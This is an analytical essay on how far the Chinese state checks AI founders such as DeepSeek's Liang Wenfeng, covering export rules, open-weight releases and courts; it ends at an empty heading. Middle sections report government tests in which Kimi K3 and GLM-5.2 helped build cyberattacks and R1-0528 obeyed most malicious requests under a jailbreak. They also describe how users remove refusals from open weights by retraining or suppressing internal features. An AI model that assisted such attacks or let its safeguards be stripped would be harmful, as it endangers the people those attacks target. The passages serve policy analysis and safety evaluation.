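In July 2024 the CSRC also suspended a system through which brokers borrowed shares for short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. Three months later, High-Flyer told clients that it would wind down its market-neutral funds, which hold shares while betting against the wider market. Limits on short selling had made some of these strategies harder to run, but a sudden rise in share prices that September also caused losses at many such funds, so the regulator was probably only partly responsible for the decision.

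Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, reports that High-Flyer managed more than $13.79 billion at the end of 2021 and about $8 billion by early 2025. Lazarus attributes losses at High-Flyer and similar funds to regulatory crackdowns, and says further pressure led the firm to turn to AI. The second claim is doubtful because High-Flyer announced its move into artificial general intelligence in April 2023, before most of the new trading rules, and Liang's team had begun buying Nvidia chips for AI in 2019. In December 2021, High-Flyer apologised to clients for poor results, which suggests that some of the decline came from its own trading.

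Under the rules, Liang can no longer run High-Flyer's computerised trading without reporting it, or trade at very high speed on the same terms as everyone else. But the rules left him in control of High-Flyer and DeepSeek, and free to spend the fund's profits on research. DeepSeek's new investors have since made it less dependent on High-Flyer, so a future rule that hurt the fund would do less damage to DeepSeek.

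### What cooperation can bring

Officials can also help founders. High-Flyer early on received the status of "high-tech enterprise", which Radio Free Asia (2025) cites as a sign of the company's strong links with the Party. Holders can receive research subsidies and pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of the usual 25%. But more than 400,000 Chinese companies have this status, so it is weak evidence of Liang's political connections.

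Other forms of recognition are more selective. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* notes that in 2023, DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of 30 main drafters of a planned national standard on automated decisions. In January 2025 Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. On 17 February Xi Jinping received a group of business leaders in Beijing that included Liang and Jack Ma, more than four years after Ma's Shanghai speech.

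A meeting with Xi shows local officials and state banks that a founder is in favour, though it gives the founder no legal right. Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes the invitations to AI pioneers as part of a broader policy change, in which China's leaders gained confidence from their developers' success and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster. The invitations may therefore have rewarded Liang more for building a good model than for any political service.

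Government departments in many provinces and cities adopted DeepSeek's models, as a map in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* shows. This brought DeepSeek prestige but perhaps little money, because a department can run the open weights on its own computers without paying DeepSeek. Moonshot may gain more from its state-owned investor, China Mobile, which has a nationwide distribution network and large data centres. According to China Daily, the two companies could eventually build Moonshot's Kimi AI agents into telecom services.

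Chips are probably the most valuable favour, since no developer can train a large model without them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, while using Huawei's to run the model. In January 2026 Reuters reported that China had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase of Nvidia's H200 chips.

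If both reports are right, officials influenced a technical decision central to Liang's work. He tried what they wanted and then returned to the better equipment, apparently without punishment, but he still needed permission to buy more of it. The reports do not give the conditions, so it is unclear whether Liang had to offer anything in exchange.

### What officials used these powers for

Officials rarely explain their motives fully, and one action can serve several purposes. The table gives the purpose that best fits each case, along with others that may have mattered.

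| Case | Main purpose | Other likely purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DeepSeek's investors, 2025 | Keeping technology in China | None evident |
| Travel approval for AI staff, 2026 | Keeping technology and talent in China | None evident |
| Limits on American capital, 2026 | Keeping technology in China | National security more broadly |
| Reversal of the Manus sale, 2026 | Keeping technology and talent in China | Deterring other founders from moving abroad |
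| Pressure on companies with offshore parents, 2026 | Keeping technology in China | Easier financial supervision |
| Closure of Neihan Duanzi, 2018 | Political loyalty and approved values | Protecting the public from vulgar content |
| Ant Group, 2020–2023 | Financial order | Political loyalty; protection of borrowers |
| Rules on quantitative trading, 2023–2025 | Financial order | Protection of small investors |

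In all five cases from 2025 and 2026 that concern AI companies, officials mainly sought to keep technology or talent in China. They limited whom a founder could sell to, take money from or visit, but left the founder in charge of the research. Liang could meet all these demands and still train any model he wanted.

Political loyalty is harder to assess because it can restrain founders without producing a visible case. After Ant, a sensible founder would avoid criticising regulators in public, and officials would then have no reason to punish anyone. The regulators' motive in the Ant case is unclear. They issued the summons nine days after Ma's speech, which suggests they were responding to his criticism, but Ant typically supplied only 2% of each loan, which was a real risk to the banks. Regulators could have had both in mind.

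The cases that did most to protect ordinary people were in finance. Ant was penalized partly for failing to protect consumers, and the trading rules were partly a response to complaints from small investors. In the AI cases, no official is known to have restricted a founder's travel, funding or listing because a model had harmed its users.

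## Whether Chinese oversight covers dangerous AI and open releases

A check on an AI company's founder matters most when the founder decides to train a more dangerous model, use it inside the company before release, or publish its weights. Since October 2026, Chinese developers have had to register with the government before sending certain AI technology abroad, and publishing weights can count as sending it. Training and internal use remain largely up to the founder. Chinese leaders now talk more openly about the dangers, but no published rule appears to require companies to test for them.

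### Loss of control, hacking and biological weapons in official texts

Safety researchers worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and about models that help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. China's national standard for public chatbots names none of these among its 31 risks. Officials could treat instructions for making a pathogen as terrorism or as something else the law prohibits, but a company can pass every test in the standard without asking its model any questions about biology or hacking.

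In one passage, TC260-003, the 2024 technical document behind the standard, went further and advised developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also advised them to watch for models being used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of this. In September 2025, Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which discusses these dangers at more length. The framework is guidance, so a founder could ignore it without breaking the law.

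| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Services offered to the public, with no specific tests for these dangers |
| TC260-003 (February 2024) | Voluntary | Brief advice on self-copying AI, malware and weapons |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Voluntary | Loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons |
| National standard (in force November 2025) | Voluntary on paper, though it supports the filing process | None of the three by name |
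| Xi Jinping's speech (July 2026) | Statement of intent | Loss of control |
| Export registration (16 October 2026) | Binding | Notice before a company sends listed AI technology abroad |
| Revised export catalogue (October 2026) | Draft | A ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that China and the United States have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The channel could help after an accident, but it gives neither government a say in what a company trains.

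### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

In his keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for new AI laws, systems to monitor technical risks and emergency response mechanisms. Near the end, he asked for better measures against loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. He had raised it at a Party leadership meeting in January, but in relation to future technologies in general.

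Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. Arcesati notes that "controllability" has been a theme of Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that defined human control broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power. Arcesati finds one hint of a narrower technical worry in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks", because inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. But she does not think the speech establishes that China's leaders share the safety community's concern about AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

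Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, puts more weight on how prominently Xi placed safety in his remarks. Leaders used to mention it last, if at all. She thinks Chinese officials saw the dangers of large models as distant while China's own models lagged, and take them more seriously now that those models are close to the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is sincere and whether action will follow.

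Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. The export rules that followed three months later restrict some releases, as she expected, but the official descriptions don't mention a government test of what a model can do.

### What developers have promised

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish how they would measure severe risks and decide which were intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. Of the promises discussed here, only this last one covers the decision to train a model, and nothing enforces it.

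In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments through a domestic industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and be more open about their safety work. Nobody can penalise a company that breaks these commitments either, but the alliance has government backing, which may make its members more careful.

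DeepSeek has published some safety test results. Its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, included a safety evaluation in the supplementary material that rated the model about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o from the previous year. The evaluation mostly covered harmful answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It provided little evidence about whether R1 might evade control, though that question was perhaps less urgent for a model of its strength.

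The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers with the help of outside experts. In its December 2025 index, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba received grades in the D range, as did Meta and xAI, while Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they would not reflect careful work that a company kept private. They also predate most of the models discussed below.

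### Foreign governments' tests

The most detailed outside tests of Chinese models come from abroad. In July 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, a set of tasks developed at Carnegie Mellon University in which a model receives a known software vulnerability and has to build a working attack on it.

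Kimi K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models on the hardest tasks, where success meant getting Chrome's JavaScript engine to run any code the attacker chose. It succeeded on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary user could get each model to do.

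Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the model as helping with offensive operations without pushback. Moonshot's service blocked many requests for posts critical of China, yet the model accepted requests to build cyberattacks. These results come from different tests and perhaps different set-ups, but they are consistent with a regulatory system that sets pass marks for refusing political requests and none for refusing hacking requests.

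CAISI's separate report on GLM-5.2 was mixed. That model also helped to develop attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models did. But it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, and harder to hijack with an attacker's instructions planted in material it reads as an agent. It also compares well with DeepSeek's older R1-0528. In September 2025, CAISI found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models.

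CAISI's choice of comparisons calls for some caution because it works for a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. The British institute's involvement reduces that concern for Kimi K3, and others can easily reproduce the finding about safeguards now that the weights are public. But both institutes fail the second test as a check on a Chinese founder. They finished their work four days before Moonshot published the weights and had no power to delay publication.

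### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. TNW reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

For a model with open weights, this is a better method than teaching it to refuse. Anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing, but they would have to supply any knowledge it never acquired. The effect was small, however. The score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next without the removal, which reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of a model's ability to attack software probably comes from its ability to write it, which Moonshot had every reason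 to keep improving.

Moonshot's reasons for doing this are unclear. The government published its draft export rules on 16 October, a week before the release and almost certainly too late to affect the training data. Criticism after the July tests, private advice from officials, or the staff's own judgment may have contributed. The company gave up some capability for safety without any known order, and published the weights on 4 November. A different founder could have left the material in, and no Chinese rule on training appears to forbid that.

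### Liang's plans for models inside DeepSeek

The best source on how Liang Wenfeng thinks about such decisions is a leaked transcript of his four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026. Liang has not confirmed the transcript. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, published selected answers in English and warned that the translation might contain errors. Liang's reported anger at the leak suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine, but individual phrases deserve little weight.

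In the transcript, Liang says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive gradually, without a critical point, but he expects progress to become "non-linear" because AI can speed up AI research. He sees no ceiling yet to what larger language models can do. He thinks the main obstacle is continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, and says nobody has found a method that works.

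He therefore wants DeepSeek's next model to help the company's own staff build the one after it. Its usefulness to everyone else is secondary, because "first it has to be good for us". He adds that the models cannot yet do this work without people.

If DeepSeek follows that plan, its most important use of each new model will be inside the company, before or without a public release. The Interim Measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so the CAC would have no filing to examine. If such a model wrote flawed training code or chose bad data, by accident or otherwise, the flaw could pass into its successor. The CAC would first see the result when the company applied to launch a chatbot, and its tests at that stage cover forbidden questions and how the chatbot refuses them. American developers use models in the same way, and METR's test of OpenAI showed how easily agents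 inside a company can escape notice. But OpenAI let outsiders look and publish what they found, which DeepSeek is not known to have done.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leaked minutes, observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. None of the investors' questions in The Low Down's selection raises them either. This is weak evidence about Liang's private views, since founders rarely talk about catastrophe when they are asking for money, and he may discuss it with his researchers. It is stronger evidence about the investors, because they were about to invest without votes and a meeting like this was one of their few chances to question him.

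Liang also told them that the government "won't give me a single cent". The state's national AI fund then invested in the same round, so the remark cannot be literally true. ChinaTalk takes it as an assurance that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully because nobody would rescue it. ChinaTalk also infers that Liang does not want DeepSeek to be an arm of the state, though he accepts that Chinese AI will become more integrated, and that he buys Huawei's chips mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. He seems to assume throughout that future AI systems, including AGI, will be open.

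### Copies that nobody can recall

That assumption matters because publishing a model's weights limits both the founder's power and the regulator's. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a model and learns a month later that it gives unusually good advice on making a virus more infectious. Liang can correct the version on DeepSeek's own service within hours. He can also publish a repaired version and ask people to switch, but he cannot change or delete the copies on other people's computers, and those who want the dangerous version have the least reason to switch.

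The CAC has the same difficulty. It can order Chinese websites to remove the files and Chinese companies to stop using them, but it has no power over a university in Brazil or a criminal group in Europe. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that after an open release, a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, withdraw the model or improve its safeguards. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, similarly told a May 2026 roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court that such releases are hard to trace once people have altered the files and passed them on (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

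Users can remove political refusals and safety refusals by much the same methods. They can train the model further on examples of the answers they want, or find and suppress the internal pattern that triggers a refusal, as Frank did in the experiment described earlier. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original followed the Party's line. Someone with worse motives could use the same approach to make a model discuss nerve agents. CAISI warns in its report on GLM-5.2 that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts.

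When a founder publishes a model's weights, the founder and the state that approved the model give up control over how people use it. They still control the next model, which may be more valuable.

### Why Beijing allowed open releases

Officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they did not consider the risk unacceptable. He offers several reasons for their view. Open models have spread Chinese technology abroad and undercut expensive American services. Dissidents could run an uncensored model, but they would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. And because leading Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, officials may expect the worst surprises to happen in the United States first, which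 would give them time to react.

The last reason is comforting only if American companies disclose what goes wrong and Chinese officials act quickly on it. It also weakens as the gap narrows.

A senior engineer at Zhipu also argued to Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computers to run them and the United States, which has the computers, already has stronger models. The argument is reasonable for threats to China from other states, but less convincing for criminals, who can rent computers or use an illicit service that someone else runs.

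Chinese scholars have proposed regulating models according to their danger. At the May roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Companies would file basic open-source technology with the government, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li would add a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Huang's proposal has no legal force, but of those Cheung and Wang describe, it deals most directly with catastrophic misuse.

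### The export rules of October 2026

In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Trivium China suggested that Beijing wanted something like Washington's influence over the release of powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos (*Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models*, 2026).

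On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In published answers to questions, the commerce ministry said the AI items mainly aim to keep the technology secure and under human control, and to encourage open source. The table combines these answers with Xinhua's account and two press reports, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) and *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026).

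| What a company wants to send abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology with which AI generates and varies malicious code | Banned |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Banned |
| Technology with which AI helps find software vulnerabilities | Licence needed |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Licence needed |
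| Listed AI technology that the company wants to make open source | Automatic licence or similar shortcut |
| A restricted model installed on computers abroad | Licence needed, with a shortcut for lower-risk cases such as the company's own cloud |
| Use of a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Not covered |

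Stan's report, which relies on a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, adds three thresholds for large models: more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten by capability. Kimi K3 would have crossed the second threshold, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). But its weights were already public in July, and the draft does not cover public technology.

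Since 16 October, companies have had to register under the Foreign Trade Law before they export any of the listed technologies, although the catalogue was open for comments until 15 November. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone on to open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), which cites the same social media account. Neither company immediately replied when Reuters asked about it.

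Registration meets the first of the five tests for this one decision, because officials learn of a release before it happens. The second is harder to judge. Xinhua quotes the ministry as saying that open-source exports will go through more or less as soon as a company reports them, which sounds as if companies only have to notify officials, not get their approval. But the bans would let officials refuse some releases outright. Kimi K3 attempted to build cyberattacks when testers asked it to, and an official could argue that publishing such a model exports "malicious code generation" technology. It is unclear from the official descriptions whether a general-purpose model with that skill would count. If it would, most leading models are at risk of a ban. Otherwise, the ban covers only specialised tools, and a founder could still publish a general model that does the same job.

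In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is still allowing the release of open models while making clear that it can stop them. That seems right, and it means the rules could become much stricter without a new law if officials stopped granting licences automatically.

The draft rules apply to technology that crosses the border, but a model can be dangerous without being exported. A founder could train a model that is extremely good at hacking and use it within China, or offer it to foreign customers through an API, which the draft does not cover. Leaving out API access makes some sense for security, because a company can monitor its own service and cut off users who misbehave. But under these rules, nobody outside the company would have to approve the model's use abroad.

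### Openness as protection against a single controller

If restrictions on open releases led DeepSeek to keep its best model to itself, fewer criminals would have it, but only Liang and the officials who can give him orders would be able to use it fully. Other companies, universities and governments would need their permission, and outsiders could not examine the model closely for hidden loyalties or slants. The comparisons of R1 on different servers and the experiments on features inside Qwen were possible only because the weights were public.

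A related benefit AISI lists is that people who build on an open model can rely on it, because the provider cannot later change it or take it away. Chinese officials and scholars value this for their own reasons. At the May roundtable, Gu called open weights "digital infrastructure" with implications for sovereignty. A ministry or bank that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can switch it off. The same applies to a ministry in another country that fears Beijing or Liang.

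This protection has practical limits. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so most people would still depend on a company to run one for them, though they could choose which company. Openness also doesn't extend to models that have not been released. If Liang succeeds in using each model to build the next, DeepSeek's internal model could be well ahead of its public ones, which would then be a poor defence against it.

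Founders can also stop publishing their models' weights. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, then changed course after R1's success showed how much attention an open release could bring. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then published the weights of its top models again with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks commercial reasons best explain Alibaba's decision to keep that version of Qwen 3.6 closed. No Chinese rule would prevent a company from closing its models if it no longer needed the publicity or wanted more revenue to pay for training.

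## Whether the state constrains founders or takes their place

Chinese officials can stop a founder from selling his AI company, but no rule prevents him from closing its models to outsiders. Three accounts could explain this: the state constrains founders, takes their place, or shares control with them in a bargain. The accounts differ most over what happens when a founder and officials disagree.

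### The argument that the state constrains founders

1. A founder needs official consent to launch a public chatbot, list the company or sell it abroad.
2. Officials sometimes refuse, and founders then obey.
3. Officials mostly leave other decisions, such as what to research, to the founder.
4. Someone who can block a person's decisions without making them is a check on that person.

Therefore the state is a check on founders, who otherwise remain in charge.

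Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, comes close to this view. He thinks the United States could learn from China's way of writing narrow rules and revising them, according to Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That advice makes sense only if the rules affect what companies do. In the Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, recorded in 2026, Zhang and the management scholar Alex Yang liken the Chinese state to a platform company such as Apple, which sets the terms on which other firms compete and can remove an app without running the company that wrote it.

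Zhang also raises the best objection, which is that the Chinese state has no strong commitment to regulating AI companies strictly because it makes AI policy, invests in the companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. She thinks the rules on generative AI offer "little protective value" to the public and are mainly a signal to the industry that the government wants it to grow. If she is right, officials refuse a company only when their own interests are at stake.

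A defender can reply that officials who block a release to protect the Party are still acting as a check, whatever their motives. Zhang was writing in early 2024, and some later rules protect users. The University of Cologne's blog, for example, notes that the 2026 rules on companion chatbots treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. Zhang herself describes Chinese regulation in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* as repeated cycles of easing and tightening, so the leniency may not last.

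This reply works for launches, listings and sales. It doesn't help with training or internal use, for which a founder needs nobody's consent.

### The argument that the state takes their place

1. A person can control a company without owning it.
2. Officials can give private companies orders that no published law supports, and the companies usually comply.
3. An owner who resists can lose the company.
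4. A founder who keeps the company only as long as he obeys is really a manager, whatever the share register shows.

Therefore the party-state is the real controller.

Milhaupt and Zheng (2015), in *Beyond Ownership*, provide evidence for the first three premises. They argue that the Chinese state has more control over private firms, and less over state-owned ones, than its shareholdings suggest. In 2010, for example, the NDRC worried that higher cooking oil prices would push up food prices. It had legal authority over the prices of only a few goods and services, but it called in the main producers three times and at one meeting told them to freeze their prices for four months, which they did.

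Milhaupt and Zheng also describe what happened to Du Shuanghua, who owned Rizhao Steel in Shandong. The province wanted to merge its steelmakers. Du objected repeatedly and tried to protect his company by listing 30% of its assets in Hong Kong, but in 2009 a state-owned rival took 67% of the company, just enough to win a two-thirds vote. The state may have gained less control than that stake suggests, because Rizhao Steel still appeared on later lists of China's largest private firms.

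The political scientists Meg Rithmire, Margaret Pearson and Kellee Tsai call the present system "party-state capitalism". They argue that the Party, worried about its own security, has extended its control over important industries by many means besides ownership. In Kardon and Rithmire's podcast *Party-State Capitalism* (2025), Rithmire discusses leaders who find markets useful but hate the instability they bring, and so seek political control over entrepreneurs. None of these scholars claims that officials run every private company, so the conclusion above goes further than they do.

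The main difficulty is that officials with the power to run a company often don't use it, and sometimes fail when they try. In March 2010 the agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies ordered 78 of them to leave the property business. Milhaupt and Zheng report that almost three years later fewer than a quarter had obeyed, and many had expanded in property. If officials could not get the state's own companies out of property, they may also struggle to direct research at a private laboratory whose work they barely understand.

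Supporters of the argument can fairly answer that AI matters more to the leadership than flats did, and that state-owned companies have friends in government whom a young founder lacks. But the known orders to AI founders concern American money, foreign travel and the sale of companies. In the clearest reported attempt to influence research, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, but it ended up training on Nvidia's. The argument is more convincing as a prediction about a crisis. If Liang Wenfeng openly defied the leadership on something it considered vital, he would probably lose.

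### The argument that they share control

1. Officials want growth and advanced technology, and they need founders to get them.
2. Founders want permits, finance, chips and protection, which officials can grant or withhold.
3. Each side can therefore make the other pay for a refusal.
4. When neither side can get what it wants alone, both influence the outcome.

Therefore founders and the state share control, in proportions that change with how much each needs the other.

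This is closest to Milhaupt and Zheng's own conclusion. They call the relationship "capture", which they use to cover everything from bribery to alliances in which a firm's fortunes and the government's goals converge. They found that the founders or actual controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private firms were or had been members of official bodies such as people's congresses. The same was true at eight of the ten largest internet companies. The benefits could be large. The carmaker Geely received $141 million in subsidies in 2011, more than half of its net profit that year.

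Founders have also changed rules they disliked. Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022) describes how technology companies hired former regulators and let politically connected investors buy shares early. While officials were drafting the E-Commerce Law of 2018, Alibaba and Tencent sent reports to Xi Jinping and the premier, who endorsed their view that the law should help the industry develop. The final version dropped or weakened many of the duties in the first draft. Similarly, draft competition guidelines issued during the crackdown that began in 2020 would have let regulators skip a difficult step in proving that a company dominates its market. The final text, published three months later, dropped that provision.

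Ant Group is a counterexample. Regulators stopped its listing even though its investors included the national pension fund, several big state banks and members of the political elite. According to *Agility Over Stability*, one of the leadership's reasons was reportedly unease about these well-connected investors. Connections that protect a founder from a ministry may therefore alarm the leadership above it.

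The state is stronger, but founders still have some leverage. The crackdown frightened investors away from consumer technology, and Zhang thinks the weak economy after early 2023 made it hard for officials to be tough on AI. They needed companies like Alibaba again. Founders probably have more leverage when growth is slow and the United States is ahead, and less when leaders feel secure.

A bargain between the state and a founder also weakens the state as a check, because a regulator who owes the founder a favour no longer has interests separate from the founder's.

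### The state's powers against the five tests

The table applies the five tests to the main ways in which officials influence AI founders.

| Power | Can officials see the decision? | Can they stop it? | Do they have separate interests? | Do known rules bind them? | Do they answer to someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filing | Yes, for public launches, because the company must apply first. | Yes, for public launches, because they can refuse or suspend the service. | Partly. The CAC earns nothing from a chatbot, but the state wants Chinese AI to succeed. | Partly. The pass marks are public, but the categories are vague. | Mostly to their superiors. A company can sue but has good reason not to. |
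| State shares | Partly. Shareholders can read accounts and minutes, but those rarely cover training. | Not at DeepSeek, where the national AI fund has 0.39% of the votes. | Partly. A state fund has policy aims but also gains when the company does well. | Partly. Company law is public, but side agreements usually are not. | Yes, to the state bodies that finance the fund. |
| Party organisations | Sometimes. Members on the staff may hear of a decision and report it. | No. A branch in a private firm has no vote on business decisions. | Partly. Members owe obedience to the Party but get their salaries from the founder. | Partly. The Party constitution is public, but instructions to a branch are not. | Yes, to higher Party bodies, though not to a court. |
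| Control of people and money | Yes, for the trips, foreign investments and listings that need approval. | Yes, for those decisions. They ordered Meta to give up Manus after the sale. | Yes, on foreign sales, where the founder wants a buyer and they want to keep the technology. | Often not. They gave some instructions privately and cited no law. | Barely. The result of a security review of foreign investment is final. |
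| Punishment | Only afterwards, if they find out. | Partly. Fear of punishment deters some decisions, but no fine recalls published weights. | Usually. A regulator loses little by fining a company. | Partly. The law limits most fines, but founders cannot predict a crackdown. | Partly. A company can appeal against a fine, but not against the Party leadership. |

Of the state's five powers, only content filing and control of people and money meet the two most important tests, which are whether the state can see a decision and whether it can stop it. Both powers apply to decisions that reach outside the company, such as a launch or a sale. A founder who quietly retrained a model and used it inside the company would avoid all five powers unless a colleague disclosed it.

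State shares may still influence DeepSeek's direction. Zhang and Yang think the national AI fund's small voting stake helps align the company with China's chip industry. Such shared interests make Liang more likely to do what officials want, but they do not help officials stop him.

The last column is the weakest overall. Officials do answer to someone, but nearly always to a more senior official.

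### Who can overrule the state

A company can formally challenge a Chinese regulator's decision in two ways. It can sue, and it can ask for administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews the decision. Central agencies reconsider their own decisions, after which the company can go to court or ask the State Council, China's cabinet, for a final ruling. A court can cancel a decision about one company but cannot strike down a ministry's rules. DeepSeek could challenge a regulator's refusal to accept its chatbot filing, for example, but could not ask a judge to annul the Interim Measures.

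People use these remedies often. China Daily, citing the top court, reports that courts concluded 2.83 million administrative cases at first instance between May 2015 and June 2025. Xinhua's *China makes headway in administration of justice in 2025* (2026) reports more than 1.11 million reconsideration cases in 2025. Many of the lawsuits are local disputes, with land acquisition and demolition accounting for 26.1% of new court cases in 2024.

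Plaintiffs suing governments below the provincial level won 42.2% of the cases that courts fully decided in 2020, up from 33.2% in 2014. The leadership seems to want this, at least for ordinary business disputes. In September 2025, the Supreme People's Court and the justice ministry published ten model cases involving companies (*SPC, MOJ release typical cases on enterprise-related administrative reconsideration and litigation*). But the win rates exclude suits against central agencies, so they are weak evidence of how DeepSeek would do against the CAC.

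Merger control better shows how often companies challenge a central regulator. Companies have been able to contest merger decisions since 2008, but MLex's *Simcere-Tobishi merger lawsuit verdict sets precedent in China, SAMR says* (2025) reports that the first lawsuit over one ended only recently. The drug company Simcere wanted to buy a rival, Beijing Tobishi, and the market regulator approved the deal with conditions. Tobishi asked the regulator to reconsider, and sued after the regulator upheld its decision in February 2024. According to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the regulator after about ten months.

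One lawsuit in about 16 years is very few. This is partly because the regulator rarely blocks mergers, but companies also have to return to the same officials with their next deal, as AI developers do with their next model. No one has reported a developer suing the CAC over a refusal.

Central agencies do lose some cases, including one to a foreign company over a very valuable product. The national patent office invalidated Novo Nordisk's patent on semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy and Ozempic, but the Beijing Intellectual Property Court reversed the decision and the Supreme People's Court agreed with the reversal, according to China IPR's *Post-Filing Data in Chinese Pharma Patents* (2026). The dispute was about when a company may rely on experiments done after applying for a patent, which is important to drug makers but has little to do with politics.

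Courts treat political cases differently. *The Rise of China's Judiciary and Its Limits*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that plaintiffs won only 1.6% of cases about penalties for speech. Courts do not review the Party's own decisions. This matters for AI because the Cyberspace Administration of China is also the office of a Party commission, so a judge might prefer not to hear a case against it. In the Supreme People's Court's annual work report in March 2026, its president, Zhang Jun, affirmed the Party's "absolute leadership".

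A ministry can overrule a district office, and the Party leadership can overrule a ministry, but nobody outside the Party can overrule its leadership. A founder with friends in Beijing may well win a dispute with a city government, but those friends can only plead for him if the dispute is with the leadership itself.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

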